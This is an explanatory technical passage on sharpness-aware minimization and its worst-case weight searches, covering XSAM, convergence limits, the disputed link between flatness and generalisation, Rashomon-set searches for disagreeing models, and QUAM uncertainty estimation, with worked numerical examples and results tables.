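$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12\,(100a^2+b^2)$$

at the point $(0,\,1)$, again with a radius of 0.1. The landscape is a valley whose floor runs along $b$ and whose sides rise very steeply along $a$. The model sits exactly on the floor, so the gradient is $(0,\,1)$, with no component up the sides. The ascent step leads to $(0,\,1.1)$ and raises the loss by 0.105. The true worst-case models are up the sides, at about $(0.099,\,1.010)$ and $(-0.099,\,1.010)$, where the loss is higher by 0.505. The step finds about a fifth of the possible rise.

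Taking more steps does not help. At every point on the floor the gradient runs along the floor, so exact gradient ascent never leaves it.

A tiny disturbance changes the outcome only for a longer search. Starting from $(0.001,\,1)$, one step still reaches only 21% of the possible rise. Four steps of length 0.1, moving back to the ball whenever a step leaves it, reach 91%, because each step up the side turns the next gradient further in that direction. Random batches constantly supply such disturbances in real training, but standard SAM stops after one step.

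*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives small-radius formulas that help predict where one step will fall short. For the round ball, the greatest rise is about $\rho\|g\|$ where the slope dominates, and about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ at a minimum, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature. In the steep valley these come to 0.1 and 0.5, so curvature matters far more than slope, whereas in the earlier example they were 0.14 and 0.05. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks while the radius stays the same, so the step becomes least reliable where SAM is meant to settle. Wen and colleagues proved that the gradient gradually turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, which counteracts this, but only in the limit of a tiny radius.

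### Lower bounds, upper bounds and longer searches

The loss at the shifted model, like the result of any such search, is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. To show that every model in the ball is acceptable, an engineer needs an upper bound, a figure that the loss cannot exceed. If no curvature anywhere in the ball is greater than $\beta$, then

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v)\;\le\;L(w)+\rho\|g\|+\tfrac12\beta\rho^2.$$

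In the steep valley $\beta$ is 100, so the rise is at most 0.6. The ascent step finds a rise of 0.105, so the true rise is between 0.105 and 0.6. For a real network nobody knows $\beta$ across the whole ball, because measuring the curvature at the current weights doesn't show how large it is elsewhere.

Theorists can instead follow the effect of a shift in the weights through the network layer by layer. Tsai and colleagues use this approach to prove limits on how far such a shift can reduce the margin between the right class and another. These limits loosen quickly with depth. Suppose a network has ten layers, each of which stretches its input by at most a factor of 2, and an adversary shifts every layer by a matrix of spectral norm 0.1. With rectifiers between the layers and no other operations, the output can change by at most $2.1^{10}-2^{10}$, or about 644, times the length of the input.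 The change can be that large only if the signal meets the direction of greatest stretch in every layer, which may never happen in a trained network. The true worst case lies between the worst model that a search has found and a limit of this kind, and the gap can be very large.

A longer search raises the lower bound. Projected gradient ascent, the method for attacking inputs described earlier, also works on weights, but its result depends on the step size. Andriushchenko and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a version that sets its own step size, to avoid tuning it for each model. They made each weight's step proportional to the size of that weight, to match the ellipsoid of adaptive SAM. The search typically converged in about 20 steps, which is fast enough for measuring a finished model but far too slow to run at every training update.

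The search can converge without finding the maximum. Twenty exact gradient steps along the valley floor, for example, would converge at a fifth of the true rise. Restarting from random points in the ball is a sensible check, because a random start is almost never exactly on the floor and repeated steps magnify even a small component up the side. Even with restarts, the result is only a lower bound on the maximum.

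Other methods adjust the radius instead of the number of steps. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) argues that a fixed radius ignores how the local sharpness changes during training, and adapts the radius at each step. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) compares the actual change in loss after the ascent step with the straight-line prediction. After the unstable early stage of training, its method enlarges the radius when the prediction improves and shrinks it when the prediction gets worse. This keeps the step within the region where a straight line describes the loss along the gradient, but it doesn't test other directions. In the steep valley, the predicted rise of 0.100 is close to the actual rise of 0.105, even though the step misses four-fifths of the worst-case rise.

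### Where the high loss lies

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined how well SAM's update points away from the worst nearby models. SAM computes a gradient at the shifted model and applies it to the current one. They first asked why this should work better than using the current model's own gradient, since a gradient from far away would contain almost no information about the loss near the current model.

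Maps of the loss at several moments during SAM training each show a flat slice through weight space containing the current model, the local gradient $g$ and the gradient $g'$ from the shifted model. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the region of high loss lay off to one side of $g$, and $g'$, drawn from the current model, pointed closer to that region. The same pattern appeared in two other convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. A step opposite to $g'$ therefore takes the model away from the high loss more directly than an ordinary step does. However, $g'$ often pointed only roughly towards the high loss, and its accuracy varied widely during training.

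A proposition in the same paper supports the maps. Suppose that the loss is close to quadratic around the current model, curves upwards in every direction, and that $g'$ is not parallel to $g$. Then for every distance $\rho_m$ above some threshold,

$$L\Big(w+\rho_m\frac{g'}{\|g'\|}\Big)>L\Big(w+\rho_m\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big).$$

The reason is that, to a first approximation,

$$g'=g+\frac{\rho}{\|g\|}Hg.$$

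As in the first worked example, $g'$ points more towards the steeply curved directions than $g$ does. Over a long enough distance, curvature contributes more to the loss than slope does, so moving along $g'$ raises the loss more than moving along $g$. By the proposition, some direction beyond $g'$, turned even further from $g$, raises it more still.

In the first worked example, moving a distance of 0.1 along $g$ achieves 96% of the possible rise, and moving the same distance along $g'$ achieves 99.9%. In the steep valley, $g$ is $(0,\,1)$ and $g'$ is $(0,\,1.1)$. The two are parallel, so the proposition does not apply and the borrowed gradient is no improvement. The proposition also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, which the loss of a large network does not do. Finally, the distance must be long enough for curvature to dominate but short enough for the loss to remain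 nearly quadratic, and for a given network there may be no such distance.

Chen and Zhou explain why extra ascent steps can make the update worse. Suppose a walker goes a kilometre east, then sees that the summit is a kilometre to the north. The summit is north-east of the starting point, so following the walker's last bearing, north, from there would be 45 degrees out. SAM with several ascent steps has the same problem because it applies the gradient from the end of a curved path at the beginning. That gradient may point straight at the high loss from the end of the path, but not from the current model. Chen and Zhou showed this on a function of two variables, since the path in a real network does not stay within one plane.

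Their remedy, XSAM, uses the ascent path to choose a plane and then measures the loss in several directions within it:

1. Take $k$ ascent steps to reach a model $w_k$, and compute the gradient $g_k$ there.
2. Let $u_0$ be the unit direction from $w$ to $w_k$, and $u_1$ the unit direction of $g_k$. Call the angle between them $\psi$.
3. For 20 to 40 values of $\alpha$, measure the loss at $w+\rho_m u(\alpha)$, where
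$$u(\alpha)=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\psi)}{\sin\psi}\,u_0+\frac{\sin(\alpha\psi)}{\sin\psi}\,u_1,$$
and keep the value $\alpha^*$ with the highest loss.
4. Update $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\|g_k\|\,u(\alpha^*)$.

The direction is $u_0$ at $\alpha=0$ and $u_1$ at $\alpha=1$, and larger values of $\alpha$ turn it further the same way. The update moves the model directly away from the worst point found. The best $\alpha$ changed slowly during training, so XSAM runs the third step only once per epoch and uses the result until the next epoch.

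In the tests of ordinary image classification, XSAM with one ascent step had higher accuracy than SAM in every combination of three networks and three datasets. Chen and Zhou also compared the two on larger or different tasks:

| Task | SAM | XSAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, accuracy in % | 77.04 | 77.22 |
| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer, accuracy in % | 67.80 | 68.32 |
| German–English translation, transformer, BLEU score | 35.30 | 35.63 |

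BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones. With several ascent steps, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached these accuracies in per cent, with the radius split equally among the steps:

| Update | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (gradient at the last point) | 80.93 | 80.91 | 80.65 |
| MSAM (sum of the gradients at all points after the start) | 80.93 | 81.18 | 81.01 |
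| LSAM+ (almost straight away from the last point) | 80.61 | 80.83 | 80.41 |
| XSAM | 81.27 | 81.44 | 81.37 |

SAM's accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, though its drop of 0.28 points at four steps is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs. LSAM+ did worse than SAM at every number of steps, so moving back from the point the ascent reached is not enough by itself. XSAM's measurements of the loss must therefore explain its lead over LSAM+.

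The measurements add little to training time. Over 200 epochs, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.40 hours with SAM and 2.43 with XSAM, and a DenseNet-121 on a reduced version of ImageNet took 16.50 and 16.55 hours. Chen and Zhou estimate the extra computation at no more than 2.5%. The largest increase in running time was about 5%, for a small network that trained in an hour.

The gains in accuracy are small as well, mostly below one percentage point, and XSAM has an additional radius, $\rho_m$, to tune. That radius can be much larger than SAM's. When training a VGG-11 network on the reduced ImageNet, XSAM took ascent steps of 0.20 but measured the loss at a distance of 1.20. The larger radius may explain part of the advantage. On a test function with a sharp and a flat minimum, XSAM always reached the flat one once $\rho_m$ was large enough, while SAM more often got stuck in the sharp one.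 In the run that Chen and Zhou plotted, XSAM measured the loss at three times the distance of SAM's step.

XSAM finds the worst direction in one plane of a space with millions of dimensions. Chen and Zhou compared the loss along different directions but did not estimate the highest loss in the full ball, so we can't tell from their results what share of the true worst case either method finds. In the steep valley, $u_0$ and $u_1$ coincide, so there is no plane to search.

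### Giving the adversary more time

Another way to improve the search, drawn from the theory of min-max problems, is for the adversary to keep its current answer and improve it faster than the learner moves, rather than solve the inner problem afresh. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025) prove that this scheme, called two-timescale gradient descent ascent, efficiently finds a stationary point of the worst-case loss, where the slope is zero. Their proof allows an irregular loss for the learner but requires the payoff to be concave (dome-shaped) in the adversary's choice.

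*Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (2026) gives a condition on the speed. It treats both players as moving continuously, with the adversary $\gamma$ times as fast as the learner. Let $\mu$ be the least curvature of the adversary's dome and $L_{xy}$ the strength with which the learner's moves tilt it. If

$$\gamma\ge\frac54\Big(\frac{L_{xy}}{\mu}\Big)^2,$$

the average squared slope of the worst-case loss falls in proportion to $1/T$ over a time $T$. With $L_{xy}=10$ and $\mu=1$, the adversary has to move at least 125 times as fast.

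SAM's inner problem does not satisfy the assumption, because the loss curves upwards around a minimum. In the steep valley, two models on opposite sides are equally bad, whereas a strictly concave loss would have a single maximum. An adversary that starts on the valley floor has no slope to follow up either side, so it stays on the floor at any speed.

*Understanding SAM through Minimax Perspective*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), nevertheless applies the two-timescale idea to SAM. It models the adversary as taking many quick steps while the weights change slowly, and attributes some of standard SAM's stalls to its reliance on a single one-step guess. Its method periodically replaces that guess with a search of several steps, and the paper reports that this avoids such stalls and improves generalisation. However, Chen and Zhou found that extra steps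 lowered accuracy when SAM applied the last gradient unchanged, which suggests that the benefit of a longer search depends on how the update uses the model it finds.

### Why SAM need not reach an optimum

Even with a good search, SAM can fail to settle at the lowest point, because its ascent step has the same length however close the model is to a minimum. For example, suppose a model has one weight $x$ with loss $5x^2$, a learning rate of 0.05 and a radius of 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent halves $x$ at every update and so approaches zero. SAM first moves 0.1 further from zero, where the slope is at least 1 in magnitude, and then uses that slope to update the original $x$. It ends up alternating between about 0.033 and −0.033 indefinitely.

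Lowering the learning rate makes the jumps smaller. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, prove that SAM with a suitable learning rate does reach the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss if it computes gradients from the whole dataset. For a general smooth loss, whose curvature is nowhere greater than $\beta$, their guarantee is weaker:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\le O\Big(\frac1T\Big)+\beta^2\rho^2.$$

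Longer training removes the first term on the right but not the second. With random batches, a term proportional to $\rho^2$ remains even for bowl-shaped losses. Si and Yun construct examples in which SAM never gets closer than this term allows, so a better proof could not remove it.

Earlier convergence proofs avoided the problem by changing the algorithm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved convergence for a version that uses separate batches for the uphill and downhill steps, with a radius that shrinks as training gets longer. Their uphill step is $\rho g$ instead of $\rho g/\|g\|$, so it also shrinks as the gradient does. Si and Yun object that a vanishing uphill step turns SAM into ordinary gradient descent. On the loss $(xy-1)^2$, which has a curve of zero-loss models, the version with the shrinking step stopped at a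 nearby point on the curve. Standard SAM's fixed step, which prevents exact convergence, kept the model moving along the curve towards the flattest point, $(1,\,1)$.

A large radius can cause a worse failure. SAM's update stops whenever the gradient at the shifted model is zero, even if the gradient at the current model is not. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers*, call such a stopping point a hallucinated minimiser if every nearby model also has a higher loss after its own ascent step. Take the loss $1-\cos x$, which has a minimum at 0 and a maximum at about 3.14. At $x=3.24$, the loss increases to the left, so an ascent step of length 3.24 passes the maximum and lands exactly on the minimum at 0. The model chosen as the worst case therefore has the lowest loss in the whole ball. Because its gradient is zero, SAM stays at 3.24, where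 the loss is almost as high as possible.

Park and colleagues prove that hallucinated minimisers exist for a range of radii whenever a smooth loss has a global minimum and an isolated local maximum. The range includes radii at least as large as the distance between the two. A convex loss has no hallucinated minimisers. They also show that, under additional conditions, SAM's updates move towards such points from nearby. In a network trained on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, they found almost no gradient at the shifted model and a clear gradient at the current one, as expected near a hallucinated minimiser. Starting with a short period of ordinary training reduced the problem and made the results less sensitive to the radius. The mechanism differs from the trapping at saddle points described earlier, because at a saddle point the gradient of the current model is zero. Kim (2026)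 analyses that trapping with dynamical systems theory in *Stability Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*.

### Does a better search train a better model?

SAM often misses the worst model in the ball, but several experiments suggest that the benefit of training with it does not depend on an accurate search. For example, Foret and colleagues found, as described earlier, that restoring the second-order term raised the error on new images. Wen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that accuracy matters. Each of SAM's two approximations (the single step and the dropped term) leads to a wrong conclusion about the final model when analysed alone, but together, with gradients from the whole dataset, they "accidentally" lead to the right one.

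The clearest sign that the most accurate search is not the most useful comes from splitting the batch. Divide a batch into $J$ subsets of $m$ examples. Give each subset its own ascent step, then average the gradients at the shifted models:

$$g'=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\nabla L_j\Big(w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_j(w)}{\|\nabla L_j(w)\|}\Big),$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on subset $j$. The corresponding average rise in loss is known as m-sharpness. Foret and colleagues, and later Andriushchenko and Flammarion, found that smaller subsets generalise better, and *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) describes them as the preferred choice in practice.

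Small subsets give poor estimates of the worst model for the data as a whole. Suppose two training examples have loss gradients $(3,\,0)$ and $(-3,\,1)$. Their average is $(0,\,0.5)$, so the step of length 0.1 that raises the average loss most is along the second weight, and it raises that loss by 0.05 on a straight-line estimate. If each example gets its own step, its own loss rises by 0.30 or 0.32, but neither step finds the model that is worst for the two together. The first example's step lowers the second example's loss by 0.30, leaving the average unchanged.

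*Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) attributes the benefit of small subsets to the randomness of gradients computed on them. It also points out that most people who train with SAM on several processors already use small subsets. Each processor computes an ascent step from its own share of the batch, because computing a common step would require another round of communication. With a batch of 512 spread over eight processors, each subset has $m = 64$ examples. A worst-case loss measured this way is an average over several different bad models.

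BiSAM, another variant, addresses the choice of loss. Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, but users mostly care about the number of mistakes. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the share of mistakes, so the learner can reasonably try to reduce mistakes by lowering it. It is a poor guide for the adversary, because raising an upper bound need not raise the share of mistakes.

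Suppose a model with two possible answers already gets one picture wrong, giving the right answer a probability of 0.1. If the adversary lowers this to 0.001, cross-entropy rises by 4.6 but the model makes no new mistakes. If the adversary instead lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4 on each of two other pictures, cross-entropy rises by only 0.8 in total, but the model now gets both wrong. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first change. BiSAM therefore has the adversary maximise a lower bound on the share of mistakes, while the learner still minimises an upper bound. Because their objectives now differ, the task becomes a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation has to take account of the solution of another. In its developers' experiments, BiSAM was consistently more accurate than SAM with a similar amount of computation. So making the adversary better at causing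 mistakes can help training.

### How a poor search can still help

SAM's preference for flat minima has an explanation that does not require the adversary to find the worst model. Near a minimum, the gradient in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$. If the length of the gradient in the ascent step is treated as a constant $\alpha$, the uphill step changes this effective curvature to

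$$\lambda\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{\alpha}\lambda\Big).$$

*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) uses this formula to compare when each method can stay near a minimum. Without random batches, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 stays near a minimum only if every curvature is below 40, because at higher values each step overshoots by more than the last. At the same learning rate and with $\rho/\alpha=0.1$, SAM can stay only where every curvature is below about 15.6. For random batches, the paper derives a condition that also depends on how well the gradients of individual examples line up, and finds that SAM leaves unstable minima exponentially faster than ordinary training. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* likewise shows that, for a fixed batch size and learning rate, a larger radius lowers the limit on the greatest curvature at which SAM can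 settle.

A single update in the steep valley shows the effect. From $(0.001,\,1)$, with a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent moves $a$ to exactly zero. SAM uses the gradient at the shifted model, which is eleven times as large along $a$, so it moves $a$ to −0.010, ten times as far from the valley floor as where it started. The ascent step finds only 21% of the possible rise, but SAM still pushes the model out of the narrow bottom of the valley. In a network whose valleys vary in width, repeated pushes like this can drive the weights towards a wider part.

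*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late In Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds that this selection happens near the end of training. That fits the stability account, which applies only once the model is close to a minimum. It also fits Park and colleagues' finding that a short period of ordinary training before SAM does no harm and can prevent SAM from stalling.

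### Does lower sharpness mean better performance on new data?

Under both the original motivation for SAM and the stability account, SAM finds flat minima. This explains its better accuracy only if flatness improves generalisation, which was already disputed before SAM existed. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the link on larger and more modern networks than earlier studies had used. To avoid the rescaling problem, they measured adaptive sharpness, searching with Auto-PGD on subsets of 256 examples. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set.

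One of their tests used 56 vision transformers trained by other researchers on ImageNet with different amounts of regularisation and image distortion. For each pair of models, they checked whether the sharper one also had the higher test error. The correlation across all pairs was close to zero or negative, where a negative value means that sharper models tended to make fewer mistakes. They repeated the comparison on versions of ImageNet with unusual kinds of pictures, on fine-tuned CLIP models and on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, sharpness correlated more closely with training choices such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper models did consistently better on data unlike the training set.

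Adaptive sharpness does not correct for one kind of rescaling that could have distorted these results. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large number makes it more confident and drives both its loss and its sharpness towards zero, without changing any of its answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements after bringing every model's outputs to a common scale. The correlation on the ImageNet transformers remained weak or negative.

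These findings conflict with the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in 2020, in which sharpness was among the best predictors of generalisation. That comparison used small image datasets and convolutional networks without ResNet-style shortcut connections. Andriushchenko and colleagues also cite a criticism that the comparison's way of summarising results can hide cases where a measure fails.

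A defender of SAM can reply that a correlation across finished models does not show what happens when someone lowers sharpness on purpose. Models trained with different learning rates differ in many ways besides sharpness, and a given learning rate may help on one task and hurt on another. Experiments that change only the optimiser are better evidence about SAM, and the gains have held up in such experiments, including Zhong and colleagues' 2026 tests. Chen and Zhou report that XSAM reached flatter minima and higher accuracy than SAM in networks trained on the same data.

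This reply supports SAM training better than it supports the claim that SAM works because it finds flat minima. Changing the optimiser changes more than sharpness, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found in 2025 that SAM often improved accuracy while ending at sharper minima. Vision transformers are among the networks that gain most from SAM, yet Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness was a poor predictor of generalisation in these networks. They suggest that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. In a simple model where they knew which measure governed generalisation, other definitions of sharpness showed completely different trends. Nobody yet knows which definition to use for realistic data.

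## What changes if the worst model must still fit the training data?

SAM's adversary searches for a nearby model with a high training loss. In many problems such a model poses no threat, because anyone who tested it would discard it. A more dangerous model does well on the training data and badly on something else. For example, a network with a backdoor classifies ordinary images correctly and fails only on those that contain a hidden trigger.

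Let $Q$ be the loss that the adversary wants to raise, and let $L$ still be the training loss. The candidates are the models $w'$ in the low-loss set, defined by $L(w')\le L(w)+t$, where the budget $t$ is the amount by which the training loss may rise. A search over the ball approximates this set by a different shape. The low-loss set is long in directions where $L$ is flat and narrow where $L$ is steep, while the ball is equally wide in all directions.

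### The best step in each set

Suppose $w$ is a minimum of the training loss. The gradient of $L$ is zero there, so for a small shift $v$

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+\tfrac12 v^\top Hv,\qquad Q(w+v)\approx Q(w)+q\cdot v,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ and $q$ is the gradient of $Q$. In the ball, the best shift is SAM's ascent step with $q$ in place of the training gradient:

$$v_{\text{ball}}=\rho\,\frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$

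In the low-loss set, the shift has to satisfy $\tfrac12v^\top Hv\le t$ instead. At the best point, the direction that raises $Q$ fastest must coincide with the direction that raises $L$ fastest. Otherwise a sideways move could raise $Q$ further without using more of the budget. The gradient of $L$ at the shifted model is $Hv$, so $q=cHv$ for some number $c$, and therefore $v=H^{-1}q/c$. Choosing $c$ so that the shift uses exactly the whole budget gives

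$$v_{\text{low-loss}}=\sqrt{\frac{2t}{q^\top H^{-1}q}}\;H^{-1}q,$$

which raises $Q$ by $\sqrt{2t\,q^\top H^{-1}q}$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides the shift in each direction by the curvature there, so the model moves furthest where moving costs the least training loss. This is the general formula given earlier for distances that follow the loss, with $H$ as the matrix $M$.

Take $H=\mathrm{diag}(100,\,1)$, $q=(1,\,1)$ and $t=0.005$. The low-loss set is an ellipse that extends 0.01 from the minimum along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. Three searches give these results:

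| Search | Shift | Rise in $Q$ | Rise in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $H^{-1}q$, whole budget | (0.001, 0.0995) | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Along $q$, whole budget | (0.010, 0.010) | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Along $q$, as far as the first shift | (0.070, 0.070) | 0.141 | 0.250 |

With the same budget, the step along $q$ achieves a fifth of the rise in $Q$, because it uses 99% of the budget on the first weight. A ball large enough to contain the first model also contains the third, which raises $Q$ more but exceeds the budget by a factor of fifty. Because $Q$ is linear in this example, the step finds the true maximum in the ball, so the whole shortfall comes from the ball's shape and none from the one-step error discussed in the previous section.

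The formula needs every curvature to be positive. A network with more weights than training examples usually has directions in which the training loss hardly changes, and the formula allows an almost unlimited shift along them. The approximations for $L$ and $Q$ fail at much smaller shifts. It is therefore safer to limit the distance as well, which changes the direction to $(H+\mu I)^{-1}q$. This matches the direction for the low-loss set when $\mu$ is zero and approaches the direction for the ball as $\mu$ grows.

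Nobody can invert $H$ directly for a large network, but an ordinary optimiser can find the same direction by maximising $Q-cL$. It converges where $q=cHv$, the condition derived above. In the example, $c\approx10$ gives the first model in the table.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

People who study the low-loss set under the name Rashomon set mostly want to know how far its members' predictions differ. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, searched for the extreme members. For one input $x$ and each possible class $k$, they looked for

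$$\max_{w'}\;h_k(w',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(w')\le L(w)+\epsilon,$$

where $h_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. Their $L$ is the loss on a test set, so their candidates are models that do about equally well on new data. They call the method adversarial weight perturbation, a name that other researchers use for a form of adversarial training.

The search starts from a trained network and takes gradient steps that raise the chosen probability. It stops when the loss exceeds the limit or the probability exceeds 0.9. With $K$ classes, this gives $K$ extreme models for each input. Hsu and Calmon prove that $K$ suitably chosen models are enough to capture the full spread of predictions, however many models the set contains. They measure the spread by

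$$2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\max_{P}\min_{r}\sum_jP_j\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(w_j,x)\,\|\,r\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_kp_k\log_2(p_k/r_k)$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, $r$ is a central prediction, and $P$ weights the models to make the spread as large as possible. The result is 1 if all models give the same probabilities and $K$ if each class has a model that assigns it probability 1.

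They tested small networks on data about income, criminal reoffending and school mathematics scores, and a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained 100 networks from different random starts on each of the first three datasets and 50 on CIFAR-10. The directed search found a greater spread than the random sample, as expected, because it was designed to find disagreement.

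Even the randomly sampled networks often disagreed. On the reoffending data, 38% of people could get a different prediction if one network were swapped for another whose test loss differed by less than 0.05. On the school data, 50% could. In a separate run with 1,000 networks on the reoffending data, Hsu and Calmon kept those with a loss below 0.685; the lowest loss was 0.68. These networks gave one 49-year-old with two prior convictions scores between 0.270 and 0.886, a spread of about 1.24 on the scale above.

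These figures depend heavily on the limit. A model that ignored its input and always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). A margin of 0.05 above 0.68 would admit that model, so some of the disagreement at this margin may come from models that have learned very little. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing the margin on the statistical uncertainty in the measured loss, which shrinks as the test set grows.

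The search on neural networks also falls short of the constrained optimum. Its gradient steps raise $Q$ and ignore $L$ until the loss reaches the limit. Near a minimum this amounts to the second row of the table above, a step along $q$ that stops when the budget runs out. Hsu and Calmon do use curvature for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. If $z$ lists the features of the person in question, the update is

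$$w\leftarrow w+H^{-1}\big(-\nabla L(w)+\lambda z\big).$$

The classifier's score depends on $z\cdot w$, so $z$ acts as $q$. The gradient of $L$ is zero at the minimum, so the step is along $H^{-1}z$. The same update works for the last layer of a two-class neural network if the other layers stay fixed.

Two other ways to find extreme models did worse. One retrained the network after giving the chosen example a false label. The retrained networks mostly did not fit the false label, since a single example barely affects the average loss. The other applied the fast gradient sign method to the weights, moving each one by 0.0001. Most of the resulting models had too high a loss to belong to the set. The networks for the reoffending data had about 160,000 weights, so one step covers a distance of about 0.04, less than SAM's default radius of 0.05. A ball of that radius can therefore extend well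 outside the low-loss set.

The directed search needs a separate run for every input and class, as *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* points out. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and 10 classes, so it would need 100,000 searches. Sampling takes less computation because one collection of models serves every input, and much of the later work uses it. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the usual ways of sampling, such as changing the random seed or altering the last layer, reveal little about the different lines of reasoning that the data would support. Its method uses networks that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict the label.

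*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) approximates the Rashomon set for image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. It presents its method as the first to approximate a Rashomon set in computer vision, though Hsu and Calmon had already searched for extreme members of such a set on CIFAR-10. The sampled models show the variety among good models, but the sampling does not target the model that is worst for a particular person.

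### Models that contradict a prediction

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) uses the search to decide when to trust a prediction. Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a lion and confidently labels it "cat". If another model fits the same training pictures equally well but labels the lion "dog", the first model's confidence is unjustified. The paper's method, QUAM, searches for such a model, called an adversarial model.

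QUAM estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right. For a given model $w$, this is the average disagreement with all other models, weighted by how plausible the training data $\mathcal D$ make each one:

$$\int D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,w)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,w')\big)\,p(w'\mid\mathcal D)\,dw'.$$

A model adds much to this average only if it fits the data and disagrees with $w$. The usual methods sample models that fit the data and leave disagreement to chance. If the models that disagree carry 5% of the total weight, an independent sample of ten misses all of them 60% of the time. Ordinary training makes a miss more likely, because networks trained from different initialisations tend to rely on the same easily learned features.

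To find the dissenters, QUAM solves

$$\max_{v}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,w)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,w+v)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(w+v)\le L(w)+\gamma.$$

In practice the search runs as follows:

1. Start from a copy of the trained model and choose a class.
2. Take gradient steps that make the model favour that class for the input $x$, with a penalty of $c$ times the training loss above the limit.
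3. Raise $c$ as the search goes on, so that the limit becomes stricter.
4. Repeat for the other classes, then average the disagreement over all the models met on the way, giving less weight to those with a higher training loss.

Schweighofer and colleagues had to search for one class at a time, because when they maximised the disagreement directly, the searches kept ending at similar models and often just increased the confidence of the original answer.

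The penalty includes the gradient of $L$, so this search can turn towards $H^{-1}q$ near a minimum, unlike Hsu and Calmon's search on networks. The limit is less strict in practice than in the formula, because QUAM checks the training loss on small random batches and a model that passes may exceed the limit on the full training set.

Random sampling can miss models that fit the training data well, as a small experiment shows. The training data were three clusters of 21 points, and the test point lay away from all of them. None of 50 separately trained networks or 1,000 random versions of a network with dropout assigned the test point to one particular class, but the directed search found models that did so and still fit the data well. On another artificial dataset, QUAM's uncertainty estimates came closest to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is very accurate but too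 slow for large networks.

On real pictures the true uncertainty is unknown, so Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether the estimates could pick out problem cases. The score is the chance that a random problem picture gets a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For a network trained on handwritten digits, with letters as the problem pictures, QUAM scored 0.937 and an ensemble of ten networks 0.924. These are the results for an ImageNet classifier:

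| Problem pictures | Classifier's own uncertainty | Dropout | Ensemble, last layer retrained | Ensemble, different networks | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of unknown classes | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| Known classes, misleading pictures | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| The classifier's own mistakes | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

The fairest comparison for QUAM is with the ensemble made by retraining only the last layer, since QUAM also changed only that layer here, which has 1.3 million of the network's 21.5 million weights. That ensemble had the lowest score in every row. With the other layers fixed, the training loss is convex in the last layer's weights, so retraining probably leads to nearly the same model each time, whereas a directed search is designed to move away from that model.

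QUAM's lead over the other methods is less certain. Schweighofer and colleagues tuned its settings on the same unknown-class and misleading pictures they used to report results, and chose the number of steps separately for each task. The ensemble of different networks had models with 5.3 to 66.3 million weights, so it partly measured disagreement between strong and weak classifiers.

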